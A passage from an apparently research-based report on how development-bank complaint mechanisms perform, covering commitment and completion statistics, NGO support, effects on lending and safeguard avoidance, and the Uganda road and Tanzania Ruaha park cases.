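| Social support, such as water, health care or schooling | 286 | 151 | 53% |
| Environmental protection, clean-up and studies | 136 | 55 | 40% |
| Compensation | 115 | 53 | 46% |
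| Support for livelihoods | 86 | 34 | 40% |

A complaint therefore counts towards the 10 per cent even if the bank trained some of its staff and the people who complained received nothing. Of the 900 completed commitments, 35 were for cash, eight for land and five for housing. The largest group was changes to how banks and projects operate. Among the five levels of change, these belong mostly with later decisions and the text of the standard, which is roughly what the theory of decoupling would predict. Some complainants want this kind of change, and several told interviewers they had complained partly so that nobody else would suffer the same harm, but it does not help families who have already lost their land.

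Outcomes also differed by the route a complaint took. Compliance reviews produced 169 of the 176 promises to change a procedure, while mediation produced 50 of the 69 promises of cash. So a formal finding that the bank broke its standard mostly leads to changes inside the bank, and money more often comes from negotiations in which nobody rules on whether the bank broke it. Complaints that go to mediation may be easier to settle with money in the first place. The published standard may also help complainants in mediation, because a company that refuses to settle can expect an investigation.

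Whether a commitment counts as completed depends on who is reporting. The World Bank appears to have kept 284 of its 412 commitments under the Inspection Panel, or 69 per cent, well above the average of 51 per cent. But the Bank's figures come from its own management, and in most cases nobody has verified them independently. The Panel has no general power to monitor what happens after an investigation, although since 2020 it has been able to verify some action plans if the board agrees. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which hears complaints about the World Bank Group's private-sector arms, chiefly the International Finance Corporation (IFC), does its own monitoring, and the completion rate for commitments under it is 50 per cent. Some of the difference may be real, but it could also arise because the Bank's management reports on its own work. A task force has been considering whether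 to combine the two offices, according to the World Bank Group's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026).

Such a report can differ widely from residents' accounts, as it did at Olkaria in Kenya, where a geothermal power project displaced Maasai families. The Panel found several failings in the resettlement. World Bank management later reported that it had completed every action in its plan, and pointed to five extra houses for families whom the original plan had missed. Residents told Accountability Counsel that 14 families had needed resettlement and that the new houses were inadequate. They also alleged that the Bank's client had paid people 40,000 shillings each to say that the work was finished. The Panel had no mandate to return and check either account.

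The interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong after a promise than of how often it does. The researchers chose complaints that seemed to have had a good outcome and usually reached people through the NGOs that had helped them. They also left out some people whom an interview might have retraumatised. Even in this relatively fortunate group, interviewees described retaliation, violence or threats in 84 per cent of the complaints. Most interviewees still said they would complain again, perhaps because they had nowhere else to take their complaints.

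Accountability Counsel's *A mirror and a map for the next generation of Accountability Mechanisms* (2025) describes one of the better results. Sugarcane workers in Nicaragua complained to the CAO about widespread illness and deaths, which they blamed on labour practices and pesticides at an IFC-financed company. Through mediation they won health support, safer handling of farm chemicals and backing for a small business that employs affected workers and their relatives. The company kept spraying from the air and fell behind on some of its other promises, but the workers still regarded regular meetings with it as an achievement. In the statistics, this complaint and one that produced a single staff training course can both be counted as having a completed commitment.

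### Why an earlier study found more success

A few years earlier, *Can Quasi-Judicial Bodies at the World Bank Provide Justice in Human Rights* (Ta and Graham, 2019) had reported much better results. Of all 239 cases that the Inspection Panel and the CAO had resolved by May 2017, more than half had brought the complainants some favourable outcome. In 40 per cent, the result was mandated compensation, a change to the project or its termination, and 15 per cent brought compensation. None of the completed cases led to a punishment. The first case that did, over a road project in Uganda, was still open when data collection ended.

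Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success. Ta and Graham count a formal acknowledgement that the project harmed people, even if nothing else follows, while Accountability Counsel requires a promise to do something. Without the cases that brought only an acknowledgement, the success rate in Ta and Graham's earlier study falls from more than half to 40 per cent.

"Mandated" also needs some care, because neither office can order a bank to pay. *The World Bank as an Enforcer of Human Rights* (Graham and Zvobgo, 2018), a working paper on the same 239 cases, explains that a case is coded as bringing compensation once someone has promised it in response to the complaint, whether or not the money later arrives. The 40 per cent is therefore more comparable to Accountability Counsel's 15 per cent for commitments than to its 10 per cent for completed ones.

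By a rough calculation, this explains only part of the difference. In Accountability Counsel's data, about two-thirds of complaints with commitments have had at least one commitment completed. If the same were true of Ta and Graham's cases, their 40 per cent would fall to about 27 per cent. That is still nearly three times 10 per cent, so most of the remaining difference must come from which complaints each study covers and which outcomes it can measure.

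Ta and Graham's 239 cases include complaints that the offices rejected as ineligible, but they come from only two offices, the Panel and the CAO. Those two account for 965 of the 1,758 commitments in Accountability Counsel's data, more than the other 14 offices together. Accountability Counsel's count of complaints is also still changing. In early 2023 its database held 1,614 complaints filed up to June 2022, and the 2025 study had 2,270 filed up to the end of 2022. Most of the additions must be older complaints, and adding them can change the success rate even if banks behave no differently.

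Accountability Counsel's method also misses some successes. It counts only commitments from complaints that went through a full investigation or mediation, although the Inspection Panel closes about as many complaints outside its formal process as within it. The Jamuna farmers in Bangladesh, who got compensation without an investigation, would probably count as having gained nothing. Neither study counts harm that a bank avoided on a later project because of an earlier complaint.

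The two studies also treat a bank's departure differently. Ta and Graham count halting a project as a remedy because it prevents further harm. Accountability Counsel quotes a World Bank account of Qinghai as an example of banks and their clients evading responsibility by leaving early.

The 10 per cent figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to file a complaint, because it includes the risk that the office will turn the complaint away at once. Ta and Graham's figures are more useful for judging the Panel and the CAO, though they describe promises. Neither set of figures measures how many people ended up no worse off than before the project.

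### Whether outside support wins cases

Complaints supported by an NGO succeed much more often in both sets of data. Accountability Counsel could confirm such support for 290 of 2,147 closed complaints, or 13.5 per cent, but these made up 42 per cent of the complaints that led to a commitment. About 40 per cent of the complaints with confirmed support led to a commitment, compared with about 9 per cent of the rest.

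Much of the difference arises at the start, when the offices decide which complaints are eligible. They found 26 per cent of unsupported complaints eligible, compared with between 65 and 79 per cent of supported ones, depending on whether local groups, international groups or both were helping. Among complaints that led to commitments, supported ones produced about eight on average and unsupported ones about five. Completion rates were much closer, with banks and their clients completing 53 per cent of commitments in supported cases and 48 per cent in the others.

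Record-keeping may exaggerate the gap. A complaint that an office closes within a week leaves fewer documents that might name a helper than one that lasts for years, so some complaints in the unsupported group probably had help that nobody recorded.

Graham and Zvobgo compared complaints that an NGO had filed or signed with the rest, controlling for the type and size of the project, the kind of harm, the region and the office that heard the case, among other things. With an NGO involved, the estimated probability of a change to the project rose from 32 to 47 per cent, and that of compensation from 7.5 to 25 per cent. The probability of a formal acknowledgement of harm rose from 28 to 37 per cent, but that difference could be due to chance.

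These controls don't measure how strong a complaint was before an NGO got involved, and NGOs choose their cases. The head of an international workers' rights organisation told the researchers that the organisation first checks whether there are grounds to claim a breach of the bank's safeguards. A Ukrainian environmental group asks for documents by telephone and then visits the site before agreeing to help. If NGOs mainly take on complaints that would have succeeded anyway, those complaints will do well even if the NGOs' help makes no difference.

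To see whether NGO help itself mattered, Graham and Zvobgo scored 150 complaints on seven features, such as whether the complaint included data or maps, named the policy that the bank had broken, and explained how the breach caused the harm. NGO-backed complaints tended to have more of these features, but the difference became statistically uncertain after controls, and these features accounted for little of the higher success rate. The main remaining explanations are that NGOs choose strong cases and that they apply pressure outside the formal procedure. NGOs told the researchers that they applied such pressure, for example by lobbying the Bank through donor governments.

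*The World Bank as an enforcer of human rights* (Zvobgo and Graham, 2020), the published version of the paper, is more cautious than the working paper. It concludes that the link was strong but "perhaps principally due to screening". One result in the working paper is some evidence against that explanation. If NGOs simply chose the cases with the best evidence of harm, their advantage should be largest in getting an office to acknowledge that harm. Their advantage there was the smallest of the three, and it was largest for compensation, which probably depends more on bargaining and pressure. This isn't decisive, because NGOs may also choose cases in which compensation looks likely. A better test would compare the complaints an NGO took on with equally strong ones it turned down only because it lacked staff or money.

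Ta and Graham note that many complaints would not exist without NGOs, which often tell communities about a complaints office and organise them to use it. On the present evidence, this support probably helps people get into the system and bargain once they are there, but the gap between 40 and 9 per cent overstates how much a given complaint would gain from it.

The World Bank has stricter and more detailed rules for projects that affect indigenous peoples, including a social assessment, consultation suited to their culture and a fair share of the project's profits. In the working paper, complaints from indigenous communities had an estimated 64 per cent chance of changing the project, against 30 per cent for other complaints, after controlling for NGO involvement. They were also more likely to win a formal acknowledgement of harm, at 46 per cent against 26, though there was no clear difference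 in compensation. Graham and Zvobgo argue that demanding rules are easier to break and give complainants a firmer text to cite. They also suggest that the Bank is more sensitive about indigenous peoples generally, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. The more money the Bank had lent to a project, the less likely a complaint was to change it.

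## How complaints changed which projects banks fund

Complaint statistics don't show when a bank decides not to fund a dam because the last one caused so much trouble. Buntaine (2011) looked for such decisions at the World Bank and the Asian, Inter-American and African Development Banks in *Caught in the Middle*, his doctoral dissertation at Duke University. His team coded information about environmental performance from 960 project evaluations, 174 evaluations of lending programmes and 74 complaints, and he interviewed 54 staff at the banks.

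A bank can learn about a failure from its own evaluators or from a complaint. Buntaine tested the effects of both, and neither campaigners nor bank officials would have predicted the results.

### How lending responded to evaluations and complaints

For each borrowing country and year, Buntaine recorded whether the bank approved at least one project in Category A or the bank's equivalent, excluding projects whose main purpose was environmental. He counted how many evaluations from the previous five years had found good or poor safeguard work in that country. He used a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and controlled for the number of projects the country received, the quality of its government, its civil liberties and the time since its last risky project, among other things.

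The World Bank approved a Category A project in about 16 per cent of these country-years. By a rough calculation from Buntaine's estimates, one poor evaluation would cut that to about 8 per cent, and one good evaluation would raise it to about 21 per cent. At the Asian Development Bank, which started from the same 16 per cent, one poor evaluation would cut the chance to about 5 per cent if the fault lay in how the borrower carried out the project rather than in its design. Neither bank made the loans smaller. A companion article, *Does the Asian Development Bank Respond to Past Environmental Performance* (2011), found that good environmental work did not make the bank more likely to approve projects without environmental risks. This suggests that the bank was reacting specifically to safeguard trouble rather than simply favouring competent borrowers.

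Buntaine then asked the same question about complaints filed between 1994 and 2007. Countries where a complaint had led to an investigation were more likely to get another risky project afterwards, although officials and borrowing governments had feared that the Inspection Panel would frighten staff away from infrastructure. On the same rough arithmetic, one investigation raises the World Bank's figure from 16 per cent to about 23 per cent.

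The table gives the direction of the change in a country's chance of getting another risky project.

| Bank | After good safeguard evaluations | After poor safeguard evaluations | After an investigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Bank | More likely | Less likely | More likely |
| Asian Development Bank | More likely | Less likely | More likely |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Not tested | Not tested | No clear change |
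| African Development Bank | Less likely | More likely | Not tested |

The evidence is weak for the World Bank's reactions to poor evaluations and to investigations, and for both African Development Bank results. These estimates are statistically significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten.

Governments that want a lot of heavy infrastructure probably draw more complaints, and they still want it afterwards. This is more likely than an investigation making a bank more willing to fund dams. Buntaine's controls may not have fully accounted for differences in how much heavy infrastructure governments want.

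Buntaine argued that the Bank went on lending but handled the next project more carefully. His evidence is that a country that had already had one investigation was less likely to face another complaint. That result appears only if India is left out, and even then it passes only the looser test. Leaving India out is partly justified because two of the three projects behind its later complaints predated the first complaint, so the Bank could not have applied the lesson to them. But people may also have complained less because they had seen how little the first complaint achieved. Buntaine did not directly measure whether staff followed the safeguards better after an investigation.

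Other research makes the idea of greater care more plausible. Honig, Lall and Parks, in *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance*, studied about 20,000 aid projects by 12 agencies and found that rules on public access to information were associated with better results when they included independent enforcement. In Turkey, one persistent request for World Bank documents appeared to fail, but staff in the Ankara office said it had frightened them and that they paid closer attention to the Bank's internal rules afterwards.

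Campaigners are more critical. In *Why Do Multilateral Development Banks Finance Repeat Offenders?*, Jaramillo (2023) of Accountability Counsel argues that banks keep funding clients who have repeatedly failed to meet social and environmental standards, and that new money should depend on those clients actively protecting communities. Buntaine's figures do not contradict her, because they provide no evidence that an investigation stopped a country from getting its next risky loan.

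### When powerful governments pay attention

In a later article, *Accountability in Global Governance*, Buntaine reached a different conclusion. He found that complaints do change World Bank lending when they strengthen oversight by powerful member states. Complaints give these governments information they would otherwise lack, and the governments can penalize the Bank in ways that complainants cannot.

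The interviews in the dissertation support this account. The United States and some European governments had consistently voted for investigations that borrowers opposed. World Bank staff said that when an allegation surprised shareholder governments, those governments punished management by delaying approvals and payments. Staff at the Inter-American Development Bank reported a weaker reaction to complaints. Borrowing countries hold a majority on that bank's board, and a manager said the US Congress watched it less closely.

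The earlier and later findings are hard to combine. The dissertation estimated the average effect of all investigations, which can be zero or positive even if a few complaints with strong American backing led the Bank to pull back. But that average doesn't measure how large the effect of those few complaints was. Gallagher and Kilby (2018), in *The Political Economy of World Bank Lending*, summarise Buntaine's work, including a 2016 book, as showing that accountability mechanisms led the World Bank to fund fewer environmentally risky projects, the reverse of the dissertation's average. The later article's focus on complaints with American backing is more useful, since a complaint that no powerful government notices puts little pressure on the Bank. Still, the finding changed direction between versions, so it can't support an estimate of how much lending a typical complaint prevents.

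The complaint data also end in 2007. The Inspection Panel had received 186 complaints by May 2026, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026), and the Bank may have responded differently to those filed after 2007.

### What staff do to avoid trouble

Staff told Buntaine that no formal procedure made them act on a critical evaluation. Delay did influence them, because safeguards slow the loan approvals on which their careers depend. A 2001 World Bank study found that the bank's safeguard and financial rules together added an average of 20 per cent to a project's administrative costs. Environmental assessments for risky projects had to be public for 120 days before the board could vote. At the Asian Development Bank, the manual for these assessments ran to 356 pages, and some staff described waiting in the safeguards division's offices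 until it cleared their project. If they missed a place on the board's agenda, the next one could be months away.

Staff could judge from a country's past record how much of this to expect, because the borrower does most of the safeguard work. *Giving Aid Effectively*, Buntaine's 2016 book, builds on the same idea to argue that governments can control these banks without inspecting every dam if they can make poor projects harder to approve.

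Complaints also affect staff more personally. World Bank staff said that an investigation took up months of management time and could damage the careers of those involved. After one case in Albania, the Bank fired a staff member, which it almost never did. A department that set operational policy considered keeping projects away from the Panel one of its main goals. At the Asian Development Bank, staff stopped working on transport in Sri Lanka after an investigation of a highway there.

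The interviews describe several ways of avoiding the risk while continuing to lend:

- **A lower category.** Asian Development Bank staff often classed highway projects as "rehabilitation", even when the work turned an unimproved road into an expressway. This put them in Category B and spared them the full assessment, as Category B had at first done for the Qinghai settlement.
- **The safer part of a project.** A World Bank energy specialist said that the Bank commonly paid for the transmission lines from a polluting power station and left others to finance the station. Asian Development Bank staff paid for stretches of road outside national parks, knowing that the government would find another lender for the rest. When plans to improve Mumbai's airport raised problems over resettlement, the bank turned to road and rail links to the airport instead.
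- **A different sector.** Between 1980 and 1994 the World Bank had supported 114 hydropower projects with $11.9 billion. By the time of the interviews, between 2008 and 2010, staff at both banks regarded large dams and coal plants as too risky to touch, although the World Bank was by then planning to expand hydropower again.

In 2006, the Asian Development Bank's own evaluators wrote that staff were steering lending away from projects that might trigger environmental procedures, and called this a rational response to the incentives.

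Buntaine's statistics can also miss avoidance. If the World Bank funds a transmission line in Category B and another lender funds the coal plant, the data show no risky project, although people living near the plant still breathe its smoke. The 54 interviews can't establish how common avoidance was either, since many were with people suggested by earlier interviewees. Buntaine noted that the share of risky projects in the banks' portfolios had not fallen significantly over time, so staff were not simply abandoning infrastructure.

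Politics also affects the classifications. Gallagher and Kilby examined the Bank's investment projects since 1990 and found that a project was 9 percentage points less likely to be in Category B, as opposed to having no safeguards, when the borrower held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Powerful governments have reason to please such a country, so the governments that make safeguards effective may also be a source of exemptions from them.

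### Fewer projects where people can protest

One of the larger effects in the dissertation is that, at both the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, countries with fewer civil liberties were more likely to get risky projects. In an otherwise average country borrowing from the Asian Development Bank, moving from weak to strong civil liberties cut the estimated probability of a risky project by a factor of nearly ten, though the estimate is imprecise. One staff member gave civil liberties as a main reason why India had received fewer risky projects than China, because strong opposition was all but guaranteed in India.

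Buntaine could not tell how much of this came from staff avoiding protest and how much from governments not asking for projects that their own citizens would fight. Either way, the result casts doubt on whether pressure reduces harm overall. If banks respond to the threat of opposition, and not just to the likely damage, risky projects end up where the people affected are least able to object. Complaints came disproportionately from countries with more environmental groups and better safeguard records, so a bank can hear about a project in a relatively open country but not about a worse one elsewhere.

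### Why the African Development Bank showed the opposite pattern

At the African Development Bank, countries with poor safeguard evaluations later received a larger number of risky projects, while countries with good evaluations received fewer. The bank probably did not do this deliberately.

The bank had written safeguards similar to the World Bank's in the early 1990s but had barely enforced them. It gave an environmental category to only 869 of the 1,746 projects it approved between 2000 and 2009. Buntaine found large dams and fossil-fuel power stations among the uncategorised projects. He suggested that more capable governments may have kept their projects out of the safeguard process. If so, the "risky projects" in his data are only the ones the bank classified. The bank created a unit to enforce safeguards during a reorganisation in 2007 and 2008, and received its first complaint in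 2007.

Few staff at the African Development Bank could remember a safeguard delaying a project. One manager said that his bank, unlike the World Bank, was not afraid of civil-society groups. When the American group International Rivers Network demanded more studies of Gibe III, a large dam in Ethiopia that both banks were considering, the World Bank insisted on them, while the African Development Bank was ready to proceed.

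The comparison is useful because the two banks had similar policies on paper. Safeguards influenced lending where an internal office could hold up a loan and outsiders could put pressure on the bank. The African Development Bank had little internal power to hold up loans and faced little outside pressure. It also lent to a different set of countries, so weak enforcement may not fully explain the difference.

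### Borrowers look elsewhere

Governments avoid safeguards too. Gallagher and Kilby cite a 2010 World Bank evaluation in which 38 per cent of project leaders, 55 per cent of environmental specialists and 72 per cent of social specialists had met clients who wanted to avoid all or part of a project because of safeguards. These figures count staff who had met such a client at least once, so they don't measure how many projects the Bank lost.

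Some governments bargained over their projects' category. A senior manager at the Asian Development Bank told Buntaine that India did not want the bank's money unless all its projects were in Category B. A $600 million railway project stalled because the bank's safeguards unit insisted on Category A, and in 2009 the bank approved only part of it, as Category B.

Other borrowers changed the type of loan they took. The Philippines moved towards loans that give general support to government ministries rather than financing a particular road or dam. Safeguards rarely apply to such loans, and the World Bank has done a poor job of checking its own version of them. According to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank's risk rating record for policy lending slammed by internal evaluator* (2016), the Bank identified environmental and social risks in these loans just over half as often as its evaluators'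 experts did. Staff were required to look for "likely significant effects", a term the Bank's policy did not define.

Governments with other sources of money could stop borrowing from development banks. In Southeast Asia, these banks were once the main lenders for large dams. By 2010 they were funding very few, while dam building in the region had accelerated with money from China and elsewhere. In northern Laos, China financed the riskier part of a road corridor while the Asian Development Bank paid for another. China itself, however, continued to take many Category A loans. It often came to the bank with the environmental assessment already written, so applying the safeguards took the bank's staff little time.

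Most of this evidence comes from bank staff, who have their own reasons to complain about safeguards. A better test would compare countries' borrowing before and after a rival lender appears, as happened when China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. *The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank*, by Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, examines how the new bank's founding members borrow from the World Bank. But those countries openly defied the United States by joining, so even a clear drop in their World Bank borrowing could reflect politics as well as a wish to escape safeguards. It could also reflect cheaper loans or faster approval.

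### Were people and nature better off?

The best evidence on nature comes from *The Local Impacts of World Bank Development Projects* (Buchanan, Parks and colleagues, 2018), which used satellite images to measure tree loss in areas that conservationists have identified as important for birds. The study paired each of 489 such areas within 10 kilometres of a World Bank project with one more than 100 kilometres from any known Bank project. The two areas in each pair were on the same continent and had similar terrain, population, farmland, roads, legal protection and earlier tree loss, among other things.

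Between 2006 and 2012, areas near Bank projects lost 1.442 per cent of their tree cover, and distant areas lost 1.468 per cent. This tiny difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers paired areas within the same country. Tree loss was somewhat lower near Category B projects than in the matched areas (1.49 per cent against 1.68 per cent). The researchers found no difference near Category A projects.

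No detectable extra forest loss is a good result for projects that included roads, mines and dams. Buchanan and colleagues saw it as consistent with safeguards working, but listed other possible explanations. The Bank may have chosen sites that were under less threat to begin with. The researchers had no data on other lenders' projects, which could have affected either group. Tree cover also doesn't show whether a new road has brought in hunters, and some damage may take longer than six years to appear.

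Avoidance could produce the same result. If the Bank pays for the harmless stretch of a road and leaves the stretch through the national park to another lender, the forest near the Bank's stretch will show little loss. The study compares having a Bank project with having none. It would show more about what the safeguards achieved if it also compared Bank projects with the same projects without safeguards, or with the projects that governments built after going to another lender. Gallagher and Kilby cite one study that comes closer to this. In the Andean Amazon, Ray (2018) found less deforestation around development-bank projects with safeguards than around those without.

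Gallagher and Kilby looked at whether projects met the Bank's own goals. Projects with safeguards took 120 days longer to prepare than comparable ones and paid out more slowly. They were also 4 percentage points less likely to receive a satisfactory rating at the end. In evaluations since 2015, the pattern partly reversed, and Category B projects were somewhat more likely to be rated satisfactory.

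The earlier figure doesn't prove that safeguards are a burden with no benefit, though borrowing governments could cite it that way. The Bank applies safeguards to projects that are riskier and often harder to build, and statistical controls may not capture all of that difficulty. The Bank's operational staff write the ratings, which measure how well a project met its development objectives. A power plant can meet those objectives while the people it displaced grow poorer. The ratings were also higher when the borrower held a temporary seat on the Security Council at the time of the evaluation, which is hard to explain by project quality.

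None of these studies followed the people living near the projects. To learn how safeguards affect them, researchers would need to compare dams or roads built under a development bank's safeguards with similar ones built with other money. Buchanan and colleagues called for research of this kind on biodiversity, covering lenders such as the Export-Import Bank of China. For household incomes and housing, this would mean surveying families before the work began and again several years after they had moved, including at projects where no lender had a duty to count them.

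## Uganda and Tanzania: the World Bank stops paying

A development bank's most direct penalty against a borrower is to suspend payments until the borrower meets certain conditions, or to cancel the part of the loan it has not yet paid out. Complaints rarely lead to either. In Uganda in 2015 and Tanzania in 2024, however, the World Bank suspended payments about ten months after residents first complained to the Inspection Panel, and both projects ended within another seven months.

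### The road through Bigodi

The Uganda Transport Sector Development Project had $265 million in World Bank credits. These included $75 million that the Bank added in 2011 to upgrade 66 kilometres of road between Kamwenge and Fort Portal, in western Uganda. The Uganda National Roads Authority managed the project and hired China Railways Seventh Group, which started work in August 2013.

Early in 2014 Joy for Children Uganda, a local group that works against child marriage, learned that road workers were sexually abusing teenage girls around the town of Bigodi. Berger (2018), in *How a Community-Led Response to Sexual Exploitation in Uganda*, describes months of unsuccessful appeals to the contractor and the government. Hers is a participant's account, because she was interim head of the Bank Information Center, which monitors the World Bank and helped to bring the case. According to the Center's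 *Creating a case that led to policy reform on Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026), the Bank denied the allegations when Joy for Children showed it a report, and said it was not responsible for what the road workers did.

Residents first wrote to the Inspection Panel in December 2014. The Panel registers a complaint only if the Bank's management already knows about the problem, and it decided that management did not. According to its *Transport Sector Development Project*, the Panel left the case unregistered to give management a chance to respond.

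The World Bank's *Management Response to Request for Inspection Panel Review* (2015) describes eleven visits by management. The first ones were unlikely to uncover abuse. In January 2015, government officials questioned 83 residents at a public meeting, with police present and Bank staff observing. The residents denied that anything had happened and asked about compensation for their land. Visits in February and April also found nothing. In May, Bank staff went with Joy for Children, met women separately from men, and heard of two cases. By November, they had credible evidence of at least three cases of sexual misconduct by road workers with girls, one of whom had become pregnant. A district leader had meanwhile tried to dissuade residents from raising the subject.

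Three residents filed a second complaint in September 2015 and attached handwritten notes from 58 people. The complaint also covered land compensation, child labour and road safety. The Panel registered it on 28 September, and the same day the Bank told the government that withdrawals for the road should stop. The Bank appointed two child protection specialists in mid-October and suspended the project on 22 October. The contractor had until the end of November to correct 36 breaches of its contract, but corrected only one and part of another.

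In its formal reply on 17 December, management admitted that its supervision had been inadequate and that the measures to protect girls had been too weak. The project's environmental and social assessment had warned that an influx of workers would lead to more unsafe sexual behaviour, and the contractor's own plan mentioned the likely exploitation of young girls. The Bank did not receive that plan until July 2015, nearly two years after construction began. Several people had also died on the site, including a child who drowned in an excavation pit. Bank staff did not learn of the drowning until October.

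The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, announced the cancellation on 21 December and said the Bank had failed in its obligation to supervise. In a World Bank (2016) statement the following August, he called cancelling before the Panel had finished a "highly unusual step" and said the Bank took it because the allegations, especially those of sexual misconduct, were so serious.

The Bank cancelled only the money it had not yet paid out, and the project was due to close six weeks later anyway, so reports of a cancelled $265 million project overstate the penalty. Uganda probably did lose money it could have received under an extension, since the contractor had finished only about half of the Fort Portal road by October. Still, the Bank had more influence through its other loans.

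### Other loans as leverage

When the Bank cancelled the project, it also suspended construction on the other projects that the roads authority managed. In August 2016 the Panel reported that the project had seriously harmed residents and that the Bank had broken its own policies. Berger notes that the Bank's policy on environmental assessment did not explicitly require anyone to assess the risk of sexual exploitation. The Panel still found a violation because the assessment had covered the risk so cursorily. On a narrower reading of the policy, management could have said that it had broken no rule.

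In September the Bank went further and withheld all new lending to Uganda while it reviewed its existing loans there. Its stated reasons included weak monitoring and enforcement of safeguards, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank withholds new lending for Uganda* (2016).

According to the World Bank's *Second Progress Report on the Implementation of the Management Action Plan* (2018), Uganda had to finish paying for the land it had taken before the Bank would resume construction on two other projects, together worth about $389 million. The World Bank's *From Crisis to Opportunity* reports that the Bank lifted the suspensions on 6 June 2017, after Uganda had completed most of the action plan.

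By February 2018, 98 per cent of land claimants along the Fort Portal road, or 2,949 people, had received everything the authority said it owed them. Most of the rest were absent, had died or were in ownership disputes. On two other roads in the project, 1,194 of 5,968 people were still waiting. An audit commissioned by the Bank also found that the authority had generally not followed the project's compensation guidelines, so the payments were not necessarily fair.

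The Bank hired non-governmental organisations to help the girls before the Panel had finished its investigation. One of them, BRAC, ran 35 clubs that reached 1,061 girls with counselling, medical referrals and training in life skills, and 37 girls completed vocational courses. The clubs were also open to girls whom road workers had not abused, so 1,061 is not a count of the workers' victims. This openness probably made it easier for victims to join without identifying themselves. A further grant of $673,000 paid for services in the two districts along the road. The Bank Information Center's *How has the World Bank strengthened its response to gender-based violence* reports on a talk by the founder of Joy for Children and states that some people in the community did not get enough support.

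When Bank staff visited in October 2015, nobody had prosecuted any of the suspects. The Bank urged the government to investigate, and in September 2016 the Bank's president exchanged letters about it with Uganda's president. The Bank later noted that the government was trying harder to identify the perpetrators, but by early 2018 no new cases had reached the justice system since October 2016. Either the abuse had become rarer or families were not going to the police. Ta and Graham argue that even a lending freeze falls short of justice for crimes such as rape.

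The roads authority got a new head, dismissed its staff and made them reapply for their jobs. Some of this would have happened without the Bank, because a restructuring and a corruption inquiry were already under way in December 2015. The growth in the authority's safeguards staff, from three in February 2016 to 30 two years later, is easier to credit to the Bank's conditions. Uganda finished the road in July 2017 without the rest of the Bank's money, apparently with the same contractor that management had called unfit. By then the supervising engineer had confirmed that the contractor complied on all 36 points.

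### New rules for contractors

The Uganda case also changed rules for Bank projects elsewhere. The Bank announced a task force on gender-based violence on the day the Panel's report went to the board. Berger suspects the Bank chose that date to soften the criticism. The task force reported in mid-2017, and Kim promised to carry out all its recommendations.

Contractors on Bank-financed projects must now adopt a code of conduct and have their employees sign it. According to the Bank Information Center (2026), the code forbids sexual activity with anyone under 18, whatever the local age of consent, and contractors must also plan for the risks that an influx of workers brings.

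Since January 2021 the Bank has been able to bar contractors from Bank-financed work for two years if they breach their obligations to prevent and respond to sexual abuse. The rule covers only projects with a high risk of such abuse, which Devex's *World Bank updates procurement policy to enforce gender-based violence rules* puts at about 10 per cent of the Bank's infrastructure projects. The World Bank's *Strengthening Prevention of Gender-Based Violence (GBV)* sets out the procedure. The contract's existing dispute board decides whether the contractor met its obligations, and either side can appeal to an emergency arbitrator. The Bank then reviews the procedure and may disqualify the firm, all within four months.

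The dispute board does not decide whether an alleged assault took place, so the Bank can act without waiting for the police. But a firm with the right training and paperwork could pass even if its workers had abused someone. The Bank also relies on the borrower to report the board's decision, and in Uganda the borrower had not been eager to discipline its contractor. The Bank's description of the rule dates from its launch, so it shows what the Bank intended, not whether it has disqualified anyone.

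Some evidence from the first years suggests that the Bank applied the other changes. It added measures against gender-based violence to four existing projects in Uganda, and by early 2018 the agencies running two of them had hired organisations to do the work. Berger, writing at about the same time, found that most of the Bank-wide reforms still existed only on paper. Some managers of transport projects were committed to the reforms, while others regarded them as a distraction from building roads.

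A second complaint from Uganda provides a harder test of whether the Bank kept its promise to supervise contractors better. It concerned land, not sexual abuse, so it is weak evidence about the task force's rules. The roads authority was again in charge, and the project was one of the two that the Bank had suspended until June 2017. The Inspection Panel's *North Eastern Road-Corridor Asset Management Project* (2022) found that the Bank had let the authority and its contractor change a clause in their contract so that preparatory work could start before anyone had approved the environmental and social plan. The contractor then destroyed crops and buildings around a rock at Merok that it wanted to quarry.

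The contractor had chosen the site in June 2018, and by October residents were complaining to the consultant supervising the work. Bank staff learned of the site only in April 2019. They did not visit more often afterwards, and they kept rating the project's safeguards as satisfactory until June. This was much the same failure as at Bigodi, where work had also begun before the Bank saw the contractor's plan.

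Management responded effectively to reports of intimidation and stopped work at the site. But in 2020 it ruled out the quarry without asking the residents, who had hoped to earn money from the rock. The Panel thought this decision might have harmed them further and criticised the Bank for having no responsible way of withdrawing. An audit to assess the damage, which the Bank had promised in 2019, was still unfinished in May 2022. Management blamed residents' unwillingness to supply information.

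### Ruaha National Park

The Tanzanian project, REGROW, was meant to develop wildlife tourism in the south of the country, where Ruaha is one of the largest parks. The Bank approved a $150 million credit in September 2017. In June 2023 two local people, advised by an American campaign group called the Oakland Institute, complained to the Panel. They complained of lost livelihoods and said park rangers were committing violence and seizing cattle. They asked the Panel to keep their names confidential because they feared retaliation.

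The two sides disagreed about how much of this had to do with the Bank. The government had enlarged the park in 2008, nine years before the project, and redrew its boundary again in October 2023. The Oakland Institute's *Accountability Now* (2025) says the expansion plan affected more than 84,000 people in at least 28 villages and that nobody consulted or compensated them. The Inspection Panel (2024) counted five villages remaining inside the park. The figures measure different things, since the first also includes people who suffered from restrictions or abuse.

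The Panel initially left resettlement out of its investigation because it was outside the project's scope at that stage. By then the Bank's management had already raised the issue with the government. According to the World Bank's *First Progress Report on the Implementation of Management's Action Plan* (2026), management sent reminders in August and December 2023 and March 2024. It suspended payments on 18 April 2024 because the government had begun preparing to move people without following the resettlement rules it had agreed for the project. The Bank was also concerned about clashes between villagers and rangers and the lack of a proper system for reporting them. In May the complainants filed a second request, and the board added resettlement to the investigation.

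In June the finance minister wrote that the government had no intention of resettling communities in the foreseeable future. A second letter, ten weeks after the suspension, said officials had stopped counting, marking and valuing people's property. This is fairly good evidence that the suspension worked, because the government stopped doing what the Bank had objected to. The government's promise did not cover what people had already lost.

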